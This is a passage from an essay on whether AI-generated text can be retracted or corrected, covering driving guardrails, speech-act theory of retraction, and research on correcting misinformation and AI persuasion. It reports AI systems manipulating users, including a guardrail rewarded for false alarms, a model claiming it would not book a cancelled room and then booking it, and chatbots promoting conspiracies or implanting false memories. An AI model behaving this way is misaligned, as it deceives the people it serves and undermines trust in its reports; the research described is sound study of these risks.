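Without advice, the stubborn driver reached the goal in only 26.4% of runs, compared with 44.9% for the ordinary driver. The instruction to ignore calm advice should make no difference when there is no advice, so it probably interfered with the model's driving. That makes it hard to know how far the results apply to stubborn people.

The simulation also leaves out the time it takes to speak a sentence. The driver takes in the whole warning before the next half-second step begins. In *Timing the Message*, Hsu, DeCastro and colleagues (2025) allow about 0.3 seconds for each spoken word, then add a delay before the listener reacts. At that rate, the 14-word warning to steer right would take about 4 seconds to say, and the car would travel 42 metres in that time. Hsu and colleagues found that a system that planned for such delays raised success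 rates by more than 40% over methods that ignored them, though their listeners were simulated too. With real speech, the last useful moment for a correction would come much earlier than one would expect from the geometry of the track.

In the direct-driving test, the monitor classified as unsafe only 56% of the actions from which its own fallback then failed to recover. It would have allowed the rest as recoverable. The guardrail still brought the car to the goal in 77.3% of runs, compared with 85.2% for a version given the exact state of the world. Pandya and colleagues offer no formal guarantee of safety and did not report the monitor's accuracy for the advice tests.

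Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, had proposed a more cautious design, in which the filter considers every response a person might plausibly make. In their example, a child asks a chatbot for help preparing food. If the chatbot tells the child to use a bowl, the child may put a metal one in the microwave, so the filter changes the sentence to specify a microwave-safe bowl. Pandya and colleagues instead used drivers with fixed instructions. The cautious design seems better suited to published text, which may reach thousands of readers, some of whom will interpret it in the worst way.

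Judging the guardrail by outcomes also does not reward truthfulness. It was prompted to convince the driver, and a false alarm that gets the car past an obstacle scores as well as an honest warning. Real drivers would probably start to ignore an assistant that raised the alarm at 72.4% of steps, but the simulated driver has no record of earlier warnings. Bajcsy and Fisac acknowledge that people could misuse methods like these to manipulate users.

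### What could replace the collision signal

The simulator records every collision, but nothing comparable detects when a reader forms a false belief or someone's reputation suffers. Pandya and colleagues say that their approach needs a simulator with reliable information about outcomes, and that many areas don't have one.

*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) had to deal with this difference when it tested whether models are as careful controlling a robot arm as they are in chat. Each of the 11 tasks was an ordinary request that something in the scene made dangerous, such as putting down a knife when the only free space was a child's toy box. Six models recommended the dangerous action in 14% of chat tests and carried it out in 47% of tests with a simulated arm. The increase came entirely from the three open-weight models. Software could read the outcome of the arm tests from the simulator, but chat produced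 no outcome to read, so another language model judged the answers.

That judge agreed with Alt on 48 of 50 answers, but its instructions already described the hazard. Predicting harm is harder. Pandya and colleagues trained a driving policy on a language model's judgments of which actions would stay safe, and it reached the goal in only 44.4% of runs, compared with 77.3% for the guardrail trained on simulator outcomes.

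Bajcsy and Fisac would count financial ruin, social ostracism and psychological harm as failures. They accept that a chatbot may not be able to detect such harm, and suggest that it infer what counts as failure from designers' rules, common sense, users' feedback and cues in users' behaviour. None of these would have worked very well for the false summary about Ashley MacIsaac. Readers who believed it had no reason to complain or seem upset, and MacIsaac, who did, wasn't the user. Common sense can identify a hazard such as an unsuitable bowl, but the summary was dangerous because it was false, and nothing in its wording showed that. A rule against calling someone a criminal without strong evidence might have helped, but it would check the text, not its consequences.

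*Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) applies rules of this kind to conversations, including autism therapy at home and work with distressed pupils in schools. Its system scores each reply against written rules and treats any shortfall as an approximate distance from the limit. In one example, a reply to a frustrated user needs an empathy score of at least 0.50. A reply that scores 0.21 falls short by 0.29, so the system generates another. The score lets a filter measure empathy, but an empathetic reply can still mislead its reader.

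Even a designer who could read minds perfectly would have to decide which state counts as failure. If failure means believing that the closed footbridge is open, the false sentence causes failure as soon as the walker believes it, and any correction comes too late. If failure means reaching the bridge after dark, she remains in the safe set as long as the assistant can contact her and she would accept the correction.

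The same choice arises in MacIsaac's case. If the failure was the loss of his concert, Google probably could no longer prevent it once the organisers closed the page, because it had no obvious way to send them a correction.

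## Taking back what was said: retraction in speech act theory

If Google had found a way to write to the organisers who cancelled Ashley MacIsaac's concert, its message could have changed what they believed about him, and it could have made clear that Google no longer stood behind the claim. Philosophers of language have studied the second effect closely, and they treat it as a kind of undoing that most actions don't allow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* points out that a person can withdraw a claim or a promise, but can only apologise or make amends for a punch. If that is right, some of what a text does is easier to reverse than a physical action.

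### One utterance at three levels

J. L. Austin, in *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), distinguished three acts in a single utterance. Caponetto, in *Actually, Scratch That!*, illustrates them with the sentence "I will help you". Suppose a woman says this to a friend who is in trouble. Saying the meaningful words is the locutionary act. The promise she makes in saying them is the illocutionary act, and it gives her a duty to help and her friend the right to complain if she doesn't. Relieving him by making the promise is the perlocutionary act.

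Her promise creates the duty even if her friend doubts she will come and so isn't relieved. Assertions create commitments in the same way. On Caponetto's account, someone who asserts something commits to having reasons for it, and the hearer may ask for those reasons or repeat the claim on the speaker's authority.

Suppose the woman phones an hour later to say she can't come, and her friend accepts this. Her duty is over, but he has already spent an hour feeling relieved, and if he turned down another offer of help in that time, her call won't bring it back.

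### Annulment, retraction and amendment

Caponetto describes three ways of undoing a speech act. One is annulment, which means declaring that the act never worked. For example, a couple might marry and later discover that the priest was a fake. They believed they had the duties of spouses but never did, so an annulment only confirms that there were no duties to cancel.

Retraction ends the effects of a valid speech act. In November 2000 Al Gore conceded the US presidential election to George W. Bush, then took the concession back as the margin in Florida narrowed. The concession was valid until he withdrew it. Caponetto stresses that a retraction ends commitments only from that moment on and cannot change the fact that they held before.

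Amendment changes a speech act without withdrawing it. A witness at the O. J. Simpson trial testified that a woman had "clung" to the witness, then changed this to "collapsed". The content changed, but the statement was still testimony. A speaker can also amend the strength of an act, for example by making a guess and then asserting it, which is a stronger commitment.

Only retraction cancels commitments that actually existed, and Caponetto sets several conditions on it. The person retracting must have performed the original act. A parent who says "He takes it back" about a rude child is inviting the child to do so. An organisation counts as one speaker, so Amnesty International could withdraw an award from Aung San Suu Kyi in 2018, even though the letter came from a secretary general who was not in office when she received it. The relevant audience must also recognise the retraction, so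 someone who promised to meet a friend at the airport can't cancel the promise by muttering to themselves. The commitment must still be in force, so a speaker can't take back an order that somebody has already carried out.

We can apply these conditions to the MacIsaac case, although Caponetto wrote about human speakers. The First Nation could take back what its chief had said about MacIsaac's supposed convictions, because that was its own statement, but it could not take back Google's summary. Google would not retract the summary merely by replacing it, because people who had read the earlier version would not know that anything had changed.

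Retracting an assertion does not in itself undo its causal effects. Caponetto notes that if an assertion made someone angry, retracting it doesn't automatically calm them. It may help, depending on the person, and how well corrections change beliefs has to be tested by experiment. A successful retraction does, by definition, end the speaker's commitment to the assertion.

### What remains of a cancelled commitment

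In an earlier paper, Caponetto wrote that a successful retraction should restore the normative state of affairs, meaning the rights and duties that held before. Kukla, in *The Ethics of Retraction*, objects that it usually doesn't. A person who receives a warning has still been warned after the speaker takes it back. A guest whose host withdraws an invitation is not in the same position as someone who was never invited. If a man proposes marriage and then retracts the proposal, the couple are no longer engaged, but they may already have invited guests and rearranged their lives. Kukla compares retraction to kintsugi, a way of repairing pottery that leaves the mended cracks visible.

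Part of this disagreement has since disappeared, because Caponetto accepts in her later chapter that the original act stays on the record and that its effects held for a time. One could then reply to Kukla that "having been warned" is only a fact about the past. This reply seems inadequate for the invitation, because a host who withdraws one probably owes the guest an explanation that the host does not owe a stranger, so a new duty has replaced the old one. The warning is less clear, because someone accused of ignoring it could answer that the speaker had taken it back.

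The guest's situation resembles that of the walker whom an assistant misled about a footbridge. Correcting the walker could not make her unaware again, and disinviting the guest cannot return the guest to never having been invited. Whether the invitation was reversible therefore depends on how the state is described, as it did for the walker's beliefs. If the state includes only whether the guest may come to the party, retraction restores it. If it also includes how the guest and the host stand towards each other, retraction produces a new state.

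Some commitments cannot be cancelled once too much depends on them. Kukla gives the example of advice on which someone has already based elaborate plans. If the advice was terrible and led to harm, "Never mind, I take back that advice" would be the wrong thing to say, because it sounds like an attempt to escape responsibility. The adviser should apologise and help with the damage. These are forms of compensation, and they require the adviser to keep taking responsibility for the advice.

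### The audience's part

A speaker may try to retract and fail. *Nevermind* (Bussière-Caraes, Incurvati and colleagues, 2024) describes a woman who bets sixpence that it will rain, looks at the forecast and says that she takes the bet back. The other party answers "Too late", and the bet stands. An employee who resigns in a rage can't return to the job if the employer refuses. A parent who has promised a pony may try to back out, but the daughter can reply "You can't, you promised!" She can't make the parent buy the pony, but if the parent doesn't, she can rightly say that the parent broke a promise.

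Bussière-Caraes and colleagues conclude that a retraction is a proposal, which the audience can accept or reject. They use a model of the common ground, the information that people in a conversation treat as shared, to explain what acceptance does. The model represents this information as the set of situations that the participants have not yet ruled out.

In their example, Shannon tells Albert that it is raining, and Albert finds an umbrella and remarks that it is blue. Before either speaks, there are four possible situations, since the weather may be wet or dry and the umbrella may be blue or not. Shannon's claim removes the two dry ones, and Albert's remark removes one more, leaving only "wet and blue". Then Shannon looks out of the window and says "Sorry, I was wrong."

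Going back to the common ground before Shannon's claim would restore all four situations and lose what Albert said about the umbrella. So they have to go back and then reapply every later contribution that didn't depend on the rain. That leaves two situations, "wet and blue" and "dry and blue", and when Shannon adds that it isn't raining, only "dry and blue" remains. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, the database recovery lost another person's row because it went back without reapplying the later changes.

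When a speaker retracts a claim, listeners have to give up any conclusions they drew from it. This takes work, which helps to explain why they resist retractions on which a lot depends. The procedure also covers only the conversation. If one person suggests fish for dinner and the other starts cooking it, taking back the suggestion does not undo the cooking.

Kukla had already replied to an earlier version of this view in Bussière-Caraes's doctoral dissertation, objecting that if retractions were only proposals, a person who said "I retract" would not be retracting anything. Kukla adds that every speech act needs some response from its audience, and that we don't want to call them all proposals. Kukla thinks it is better to say that a retraction is a real act that sometimes fails. Bussière-Caraes and colleagues are willing to accept the consequence Kukla wants to avoid, since they treat assertions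 and commands as proposals too.

On both accounts, the speaker usually can't undo a speech act alone, so the choice of name matters little for reversibility. The audience's power over the undoing matters more, and it varies. Kukla points out that a host can withdraw an invitation whether or not the guest agrees, and that anyone can withdraw consent to sex, while a person who has made a bet often needs the other side's permission to withdraw it. People generally make it easy to give up a claim on somebody else, such as a question or a request, and hard to escape a duty. A promise is therefore among the harder speech acts to reverse, and an unanswered question is among the easiest.

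### Whether a model has anything to retract

All these accounts assume a speaker who holds the commitment, and it isn't obvious that text from a language model has such a speaker.

Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, set out the case that chatbots make assertions. Developers train them to be informative, and people use them because they often are. A falsehood worries us in a chatbot's answer to a factual question but not in a short story it writes, which suggests that only the answer presents something as a fact. Much like people who have asserted something, chatbots also produce reasons when a user challenges them and take back statements that turn out to be unsupported. *The Polite Liar* (2025) applies Austin's levels directly to models. When a model without access to a calendar outputs "The meeting is at 3 PM", the paper counts this as an assertion that the model is in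 no position to make.

Sceptics answer that an asserter must understand the words, have beliefs and intentions, and keep track of what the listener thinks, and they doubt that chatbots do. Butlin and Viebahn (2025) raise an objection that bears more directly on retraction. In *AI assertion*, they argue that an asserter must be something others can sanction. They imagine a thermometer with a button for reporting wrong readings, which recalibrates itself after enough complaints. People keep track of its accuracy and it responds to their complaints, but losing credibility isn't bad for the thermometer, so nobody has sanctioned it. They think language models are in the same position, even those trained to be correct. The forum post *LLM-generated text is not testimony* similarly argues that people who publicly assert something should stake some of their reputation on it.

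The thermometer example is a good reason not to equate correction with sanction, but it is less clear that asserting requires having something to lose. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) discusses an argument against that requirement before rejecting the idea that present models can assert. If an airport employee's announcement over a loudspeaker is an assertion, the argument goes, it is hard to see why the same announcement made by a computer isn't, since passengers rely on both equally.

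One answer is that the airport asserts it through the computer. Nickel, whose work Williams and Bayne discuss, compares machines to an eight-year-old whose father sends her to buy flour. When she asks for the flour, she is making her father's request. The comparison fits a police department that uses software to issue traffic fines, since the department endorses all the fines in advance. Williams and Bayne doubt that it fits a general chatbot, because no person composed or approved the particular sentence the chatbot produces.

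Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, accepts the proxy view for a customer who orders chocolate through a voice assistant. The contract is with Amazon, which has to correct the mistake if socks arrive instead. But if a future assistant that is still learning its owner's habits wrongly says that the sun is shining, Löhr thinks it would be inappropriate to hold Amazon responsible. Nobody would then be responsible for the commitment the assertion created. Löhr says we can either broaden our idea of responsibility to include the chatbot, which he prefers, or accept that it wasn't speaking at all. The argument seems weaker for a product that the company could have tested or restricted before sale, and a disclaimer that the device is still learning doesn't show that the company owes its customers nothing.

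In *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, Mallory (2023) treats conversation with a chatbot as make-believe, in which the user pretends that the chatbot is a speaker, much as a child pretends that a cardboard box is a fire engine. Williams and Bayne object that this makes a chatbot too much like a calculator. They prefer to call its outputs "proto-assertions", by analogy with a toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked what she did that day. The toddler has some of the abilities needed to make an assertion, and others only in part.

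These views have different consequences for taking a text back:

| Who asserts, if anyone | Who could retract | What the chatbot's own "I was wrong" does |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot | The chatbot | Can cancel its commitment |
| A company, through the chatbot | The company | Counts if the chatbot also speaks for the company when it retracts |
| A character in a game of make-believe | The character | Changes the game and no real commitment |
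| Nobody | Nobody | Has no commitment to cancel |

On the proto-assertion view there is presumably a partial commitment, and it is hard to say what cancelling one would involve.

If nobody asserts anything when a chatbot generates text, the closest available remedy is annulment, such as a company announcing that its chatbot's output was never an assertion. That would change nothing for a reader who had already believed the output and acted on it. Text with no speaker behind it creates no commitments, but this does not make it easier to reverse, because commitments are the effect of speech that people can most reliably undo by speaking again. The effects that remain are beliefs, feelings and decisions, which no retraction cancels. The reader also has nobody to ask for reasons, and nobody can publicly withdraw the claim.

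Scientific publishing has a partial solution. BMJ's *Why journal editors should stop policing authorship* (2026) argues that journals need a guarantor, "an identifiable, sanctionable human" who vouches for a text's claims and sources, whether a person or a model wrote it. A guarantor would satisfy Butlin and Viebahn's requirement and could retract what a model had written. This is practical for a journal article, but nobody can vouch for every reply that a popular chatbot gives.

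### When a chatbot outputs "I was wrong"

Suppose a chatbot tells the walker that the footbridge is open. She objects that she has seen a barrier, and it replies, "I was wrong, the bridge is closed." The next day another walker asks the same question and gets the original answer. This can easily happen because the correction was added to the text of the first conversation but did not change the model, so a new conversation starts without it.

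Bussière-Caraes and colleagues count "Sorry, I was wrong" as a retraction when Shannon says it to Albert. If a chatbot can make assertions, the same words should also count as a retraction in the first walker's conversation. She accepts it, so she and the chatbot no longer share the claim that the bridge is open. Their model doesn't cover the second walker, who has a different common ground.

Kukla's account is stricter, because a speaker can't retract a claim to one listener and go on treating it as good for others. A person can apologise to someone in particular but, as Kukla puts it, "I retract my speech act from the world." The speaker must also convincingly stop relying on the claim. By this standard, the chatbot's retraction fails as soon as the second walker gets the old answer.

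Caponetto's view is in between. In a case from Kukla and Steinberg, a technology executive says in an interview that women don't make good programmers, retracts this under pressure and continues to hire only men. Kukla and Steinberg hold that his conduct makes the retraction fail. Caponetto thinks that the retraction is defective but succeeds, because a reporter could no longer properly demand his evidence for the original claim. If we treat the chatbot in the same way, it has retracted its answer to the first walker, and repeating the answer to the second counts against its sincerity in saying it was wrong.

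The result also depends on who the speaker is. If the company speaks in both conversations, it has contradicted itself, and the retraction is insincere or void. Kukla would say that the company never retracted. If each conversation has its own speaker, there is no contradiction and the retraction is valid. But the speaker who gave the first answer is gone once the conversation ends, so no one can hold that speaker to the retraction later.

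Caponetto's standard seems enough for the walker, who only needs to know whether she can still rely on the answer. It is not enough for somebody in MacIsaac's position, who needs the false accusation to stop. A chatbot might withdraw the accusation every time a user objected and still repeat it to everyone who didn't, so for him only something like Kukla's standard would count as taking it back. The same problem arises in defamation law when a falsehood reappears after its subject has complained.

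Chatbots often add an apology when they retract a claim. *beyond bullshit* concludes that such apologies are bullshit, because a morally serious apology requires moral agency. That doesn't settle whether a chatbot's retraction can work, since people can retract a claim without remorse, as when an executive withdraws one only to end a scandal.

Models may also fail to produce the words of a retraction at all. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, asked three small models questions such as "Name a politician who was born in New York City". They kept the wrong answers that the model contradicted when asked a separate question, such as where the politician was born. Then they let the model continue writing after its wrong answer to see whether it would acknowledge the mistake. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 1.5% to about 26%. They left out reasoning models, which often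 correct themselves while working through a problem.

Yang and Jia could also change the retraction rate by altering a model's internal activity at the end of the answer. Pushing it towards the pattern typical of incorrect answers made the models retract more than 70% of all their answers, both right and wrong. Pushing it the other way brought the rate close to zero. Neither change gave the models new evidence about politicians. Without this interference, between 77% and 99% of the retracted answers were wrong. An unprompted "I was wrong" was therefore good evidence of a mistake in these tests, but its absence was little evidence that an answer was right, because the models did not retract most of their wrong answers. Yang and Jia count any immediate acknowledgement of error as a retraction, so their figures don't show whether the model would repeat the claim to someone else.

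Promises offer a better test of whether a cancellation lasts, because researchers can observe what an agent does afterwards. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) simulated a company chat channel in which an assistant promised a team member that it would do something later, such as book a room once the agenda was final. In some runs, the person who had asked for the room cancelled the request. Kukla would call this a release and not a retraction, because it comes from the person who was promised and not from the speaker, but it should end the duty just as completely.

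With no written policy on cancellations, Qwen3.5-9B still carried out the promise in 69% of the runs in which that person had directly cancelled it. It typically replied with something like "Understood. I won't book Maple for Friday", then booked the room a few turns later when the agenda was ready. Qwen3.8-27B, a larger model from the same family, never carried out a promise that person had cancelled, but it dropped the promise in 89% of runs when a colleague with no authority to cancel it told it to. OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol did the same in 83%. Adding a paragraph of policy stating who may cancel a request largely fixed this problem in both larger models, but Qwen3.5-9B still booked rooms after the request had been cancelled.

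A ledger in which the agent recorded its own promises, and whether anyone entitled to cancel them had done so, helped with that fault. With it, four of the five models tested stopped carrying out cancelled promises. For gpt-6-luna, adding the ledger to the policy raised the share of fully correct responses from 49% to 83%. Bussière-Caraes and colleagues assume that people remember both that somebody made a commitment and that it has ended, and the ledger keeps this record for the agent. It covers one channel and a handful of promises. To keep its chatbot from repeating a false answer about a footbridge, a company would need a similar record that applied to every conversation the chatbot has.

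## The warehouse fire experiments: whether corrections undo false beliefs

Since 1988, psychologists have used a story about a warehouse fire to test whether people give up a false belief when someone corrects it. Participants read that something stored in the warehouse probably fed the fire, and later read that it was never there. Many still use it to explain the fire. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect.

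### Paint and gas cylinders in a closet

Wilkes and Leatherbarrow introduced the task. Johnson and Seifert (1992, *Memory and Discredited Information*) gave a version of it to 64 students at the University of Michigan. The students read 13 short messages about a warehouse fire, one to a page, and could not turn back. In the fifth message, a police investigator reported that a closet had held cans of oil paint and pressurised gas cylinders. In the twelfth, some students read that the same investigator now said the closet had been empty. A control group read from the start that it was empty.

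The students then wrote down what they remembered, spent ten minutes on an unrelated task and answered a questionnaire. Ten of its questions asked for explanations, such as what could have caused the explosions. A student who answered "gas cylinders" was relying on the withdrawn report. Students who had read the correction gave significantly more such answers than the control group.

A year later, in *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory*, Johnson and Seifert (1993) tested whether a correction works better when it comes with another explanation. They divided 81 students into four groups and counted two things, shown here as averages per student.

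| What the group read | Answers that fit the paint and gas | Direct mentions of the paint or gas |
|---|---|---|
| Paint and gas, never corrected | 4.32 | 3.47 |
| Paint and gas, then a correction | 4.14 | 3.71 |
| Paint and gas, a correction, then signs of arson | 2.60 | 3.25 |
| Signs of arson only | 2.10 | 0.29 |

The correction alone made almost no difference, although 95.2% of the students who received it recalled it. It worked much better when the next message pointed to arson by reporting petrol-soaked rags in the storage hall. Students who read both messages gave only 0.5 more answers that fitted the paint and gas than students who had read only about arson. (Blaming carelessness also counted as a fitting answer, so even students who had never heard of the paint scored above zero.) Arson had largely replaced the paint and gas as the explanation for students who read both messages,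 but they still mentioned the paint or gas directly about as often as everyone else who had read about them.

Another experiment in the same paper, with 61 students, has a better baseline than the arson-only group, which read about arson when the corrected group did not. Students who read that the closet was empty, and that a shop across the street sold paint and gas, gave 1.13 fitting answers on average. Students who read that the closet held paint and gas gave 3.88, or 3.40 if they also read the correction. The correction therefore removed less than a fifth of the difference between the first two groups.

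The experiments had small groups read a single story, and the task measured how often people used a cause, which isn't quite the same as believing in it. When asked directly what was responsible for the fire, only 13.1% of the 61 students named the paint and gas.

### Why people keep using a withdrawn cause

One possible reason is that readers draw conclusions before the correction arrives and don't revise them afterward. Johnson and Seifert tested this in 1992 by giving some students the correction in the very next message, which left them little time to conclude anything. These students relied on the paint and gas as much as those who got the correction in the twelfth message. People must therefore also draw new conclusions from the withdrawn report after reading that it was wrong.

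Another explanation is failed retrieval, in which a question brings the paint to mind but not the correction. Most students could recall the correction when asked about it, but someone trying to explain an explosion may not think of it. *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction*, which used new stories about fictional events, supports this account. Participants relied less on a withdrawn claim when the correction repeated the claim, and they also remembered the correction better. These results count against some researchers' fear that repeating a falsehood would make it more familiar and so more believable.

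The remaining explanation is that a correction leaves a gap in the reader's account of events. Without the paint, nothing explains the explosions, so the reader falls back on the paint. This would explain why news of arson helped so much. It also fits the results for the shop across the street. About 80% of those students recalled that the shop sold paint and gas, but they rarely used this in their answers, so remembering the materials isn't enough unless they also explain something.

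The gap and retrieval-failure explanations are compatible, since a reader who still needs to explain the fire may search memory and recall the paint before the correction. *To be continued* describes newer theories in which people remember the correction but still rely on the falsehood, because of their motives or the way they reason. Relying on it may sometimes be reasonable. In the warehouse story, firefighters report thick, oily smoke and toxic fumes, but later messages list mostly paper and office supplies, so a careful reader might suspect that the closet had held paint after all.

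If the gap left by a retraction matters, simply denying the false summary about Ashley MacIsaac would have corrected it poorly. A better correction would also have said that the articles were about another man with the same last name, since that explains where the accusation came from.

### How much a correction removes

Corrections usually work better than they did in the warehouse experiments, where they looked nearly useless. *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness* reports that a correction typically makes people rely less on a falsehood, though they often still rely on it more than people who never read it.

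*A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) gives the best estimate of how much of a falsehood's effect remains after a correction. It combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that corrections do not entirely eliminate the effect. The remaining effect was small, a correlation of −0.05, or about a tenth of a standard deviation. With a p-value of 0.045, it was only just statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level.

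Corrections also remove much of a false belief. In *How to Unring the Bell*, another meta-analysis, Walter and Murphy concluded that corrections have a moderate influence on belief in falsehoods. A later paper, discussed below, reports their estimate for corrections that come after the falsehood as 0.82 standard deviations, which is large by the usual convention. The two meta-analyses are compatible because a correction can remove most of a false belief and still leave some of it.

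Conditions for correcting a falsehood are often worse outside a laboratory, though. Walter and Murphy found that real falsehoods are harder to correct than ones made up for a study. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections work better when they come from the source of the falsehood, and worse when that source seemed credible, when people had encountered the falsehood several times, or when the correction came late. Most of these obstacles apply to a false search summary that people share for a week before anyone corrects it.

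Researchers disagree most about whether corrections work on science misinformation. Chan and Albarracín combined 75 studies and estimated the effect of corrections at 0.11 standard deviations, with a confidence interval that included zero. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) dispute this result in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, and Chan and Albarracín (2025) restate it in a reply. Any such average is hard to interpret without knowing who the corrected readers were compared with. A difference near zero means that corrections fail if the comparison group saw the falsehood without a correction, but that they succeed completely if the group never saw the falsehood.

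The most relevant evidence for someone in MacIsaac's position concerns false claims about a person. *Did he or didn't he?* reports three experiments in which readers saw a description of someone that included one damaging falsehood. The falsehood strongly worsened their impression of that person. After a retraction, one experiment found a small lasting effect and the other two found none. The three combined gave no conclusive evidence that the damage persisted. This is encouraging, but every reader in the retraction groups received the retraction, and Google could not have ensured that for the readers of its summary.

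### Correcting text from a language model

In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) asked whether the same pattern holds when a language model writes the falsehood. In two experiments with 1,223 Americans, they used ChatGPT to write a one-sided article in favour of trickle-down economics, the idea that tax cuts for the rich benefit everyone. Participants read the article, did a word puzzle for a minute, and then rated statements such as one claiming that lower taxes for high earners would help all of society.

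The article swayed people about equally whether its byline named ChatGPT or a human author. ChatGPT's own disclaimer that it can make mistakes had no detectable effect when it followed the article. A longer warning about bias and invented facts in AI text, shown before the article, made people trust AI less in general but did not significantly reduce the article's influence.

In the second experiment, the article included made-up experts and statistics. Some participants then read a 77-word correction with the usual criticisms of the theory and a notice that fact-checkers had found several of the arguments misleading. The correction reduced the article's influence by 0.36 standard deviations but did not eliminate it. Only readers who received both the warning and the correction were statistically indistinguishable from people who had never read the misleading arguments. Even for this group,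 the data favoured "no remaining effect" over "some effect" by only about two to one.

Labels seem to be weak for video as well. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, ran three experiments with 673 participants. In one, a fictional official appeared to admit taking a bribe. Of the people who saw the fake video without a warning, 86.5% judged him guilty because of it. Among those told beforehand that this particular video was fake, 47.1% still did, compared with 10.4% of those who saw a version with the confession covered by noise. Many who relied on the video said they believed the warning. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that a fake confession inside a made-up story may have confused people about what counted as evidence. For written reports, *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued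 influence of misinformation* (2010) similarly found that even a detailed advance explanation of misinformation's continued influence only weakened it.

Telling people that a machine wrote a text, or that it may be false, does much less to undo false beliefs than explaining what is wrong with it. The most successful correction in this research explained the errors at length. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discuss it with a chatbot. They instructed the chatbot to argue either for the theory or against it.

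In the first of their four studies, with 1,092 people, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. When the model argued for the theory, average belief rose by 13.6 points from about 55 on a 100-point scale. The researchers then told participants that the model had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims one by one. Belief fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below its starting level. With the ordinary GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.9 points and then fell by 15.4.

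This is the best evidence so far that a correction can undo a belief caused by a chatbot. Belief fell below its starting level because participants had been half convinced to begin with, and the second conversation gave them new reasons to doubt the theory. But the conditions were close to ideal. The correction came within the same session, dealt with exactly what each person had read and had their full attention. Costello and colleagues measured the result immediately, by asking how likely the theory was. They did not ask indirect questions like those about the fire, which might have revealed influence that a direct question misses.

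In their third study, GPT-4o produced text that such a correction might not counteract. Even when they told it to use only accurate information, it raised belief by 4.55 points, partly by arranging true statements to suggest a false conclusion. Rebutting false claims would achieve little there, because few of the claims were false.

In the fourth study, participants drafted a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and rated how likely they were to share it. When Claude Opus 4.6 argued for a theory, it raised belief by 23.2 points, but the share of people who would post in the theory's favour rose by only 8.8 percentage points, which could be due to chance. People may therefore believe a falsehood without passing it on, which would make it easier to correct because fewer people would need to see the correction. However, the posts were hypothetical, because the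 researchers thought it unethical to have people spread conspiracy theories.

### How long the effect lasts if nobody corrects it

The effects of persuasion might partly fade over time, even without a correction. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) has the longest follow-up. Participants discussed British policy questions, for a median of 14 minutes, with either an AI or a human persuader. Some of the human persuaders were champion debaters. Five to ten months later, 2,782 participants rated their opinions again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, so about 14% of it remained. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero.

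*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. The two results come from different models and study designs, so they can't be treated as points on one decay curve, but together they suggest that most of the change fades within a year and a small part remains.

Most of these conversations argued for ordinary political positions, so they test persuasion in general more than falsehood. But the persuaders did make inaccurate claims, and these were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. The number of inaccurate claims a persuader made had almost no relation to whether participants felt their partner had lied, and people who don't suspect an error have no reason to look for a correction.

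Other effects have shown no sign of fading, though over shorter periods. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), about 50 people rated moral judgments before and after talking to a chatbot that tried to shift them. The average proportional shift was 0.087 immediately and 0.158 two weeks later, compared with −0.020 and 0.030 after a neutral conversation. Because the sample was small and the two-week result only just reached significance, this is reasonable evidence that the effect lasted but poor evidence that it grew.

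False memories also persisted. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), people answered questions as witnesses to a robbery, either from chatbots or on questionnaires. Some questions assumed things that had not happened. Interviews by a generative chatbot produced false memories in 36.4% of the relevant responses, compared with 21.6% for a questionnaire. A week later, the chatbot's rate was 36.8%. Perhaps opinions about policy fade because people keep hearing other opinions, while nothing in an ordinary week reminds a witness what the robbers looked like. The study did not test whether a correction would have helped.

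PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* describes a later experiment in which people who talked to a misleading chatbot also became less confident in their accurate memories. Correcting the false detail might not restore that confidence.

All these figures are averages, so the 1.9 points left after Hackenburg and colleagues' conversations could mean that everybody moved slightly, or that most people returned to their old opinion while a few remained fully persuaded. The difference matters to the person harmed, because a single convinced organiser was enough for MacIsaac to lose a concert. The participants had also agreed to take part, and researchers who deceive people usually have to tell them so afterwards. At the end of the session, Costello and colleagues corrected the people they had misled, so their study cannot show how long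 those beliefs would have lasted otherwise. No experiment could ethically ruin someone's reputation or savings to see whether a correction would repair the damage.

A few studies follow what people did afterwards. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) gave patients a health chatbot that stopped working after their visit to the doctor, then tracked them three to six months later. They used outpatient care about as much as other patients. The effect on which diagnostic tests they received seemed to persist, while the effect on prescriptions did not, and the paper calls this evidence suggestive. Patients could also have kept consulting other chatbots, so the persistence may not reflect a lasting effect of this one.

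Hackenburg and colleagues also tested persuasion with real money. After a conversation, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21 pence more on average than people who had talked about something unrelated. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered them another chance to donate, and the earlier conversation no longer had a detectable effect on what they gave. A correction at that point would have had little persuasion left to undo, and it would not have returned the money the charity had already received.

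## Walters, Starbuck and the Munich publishers: defamation by AI output

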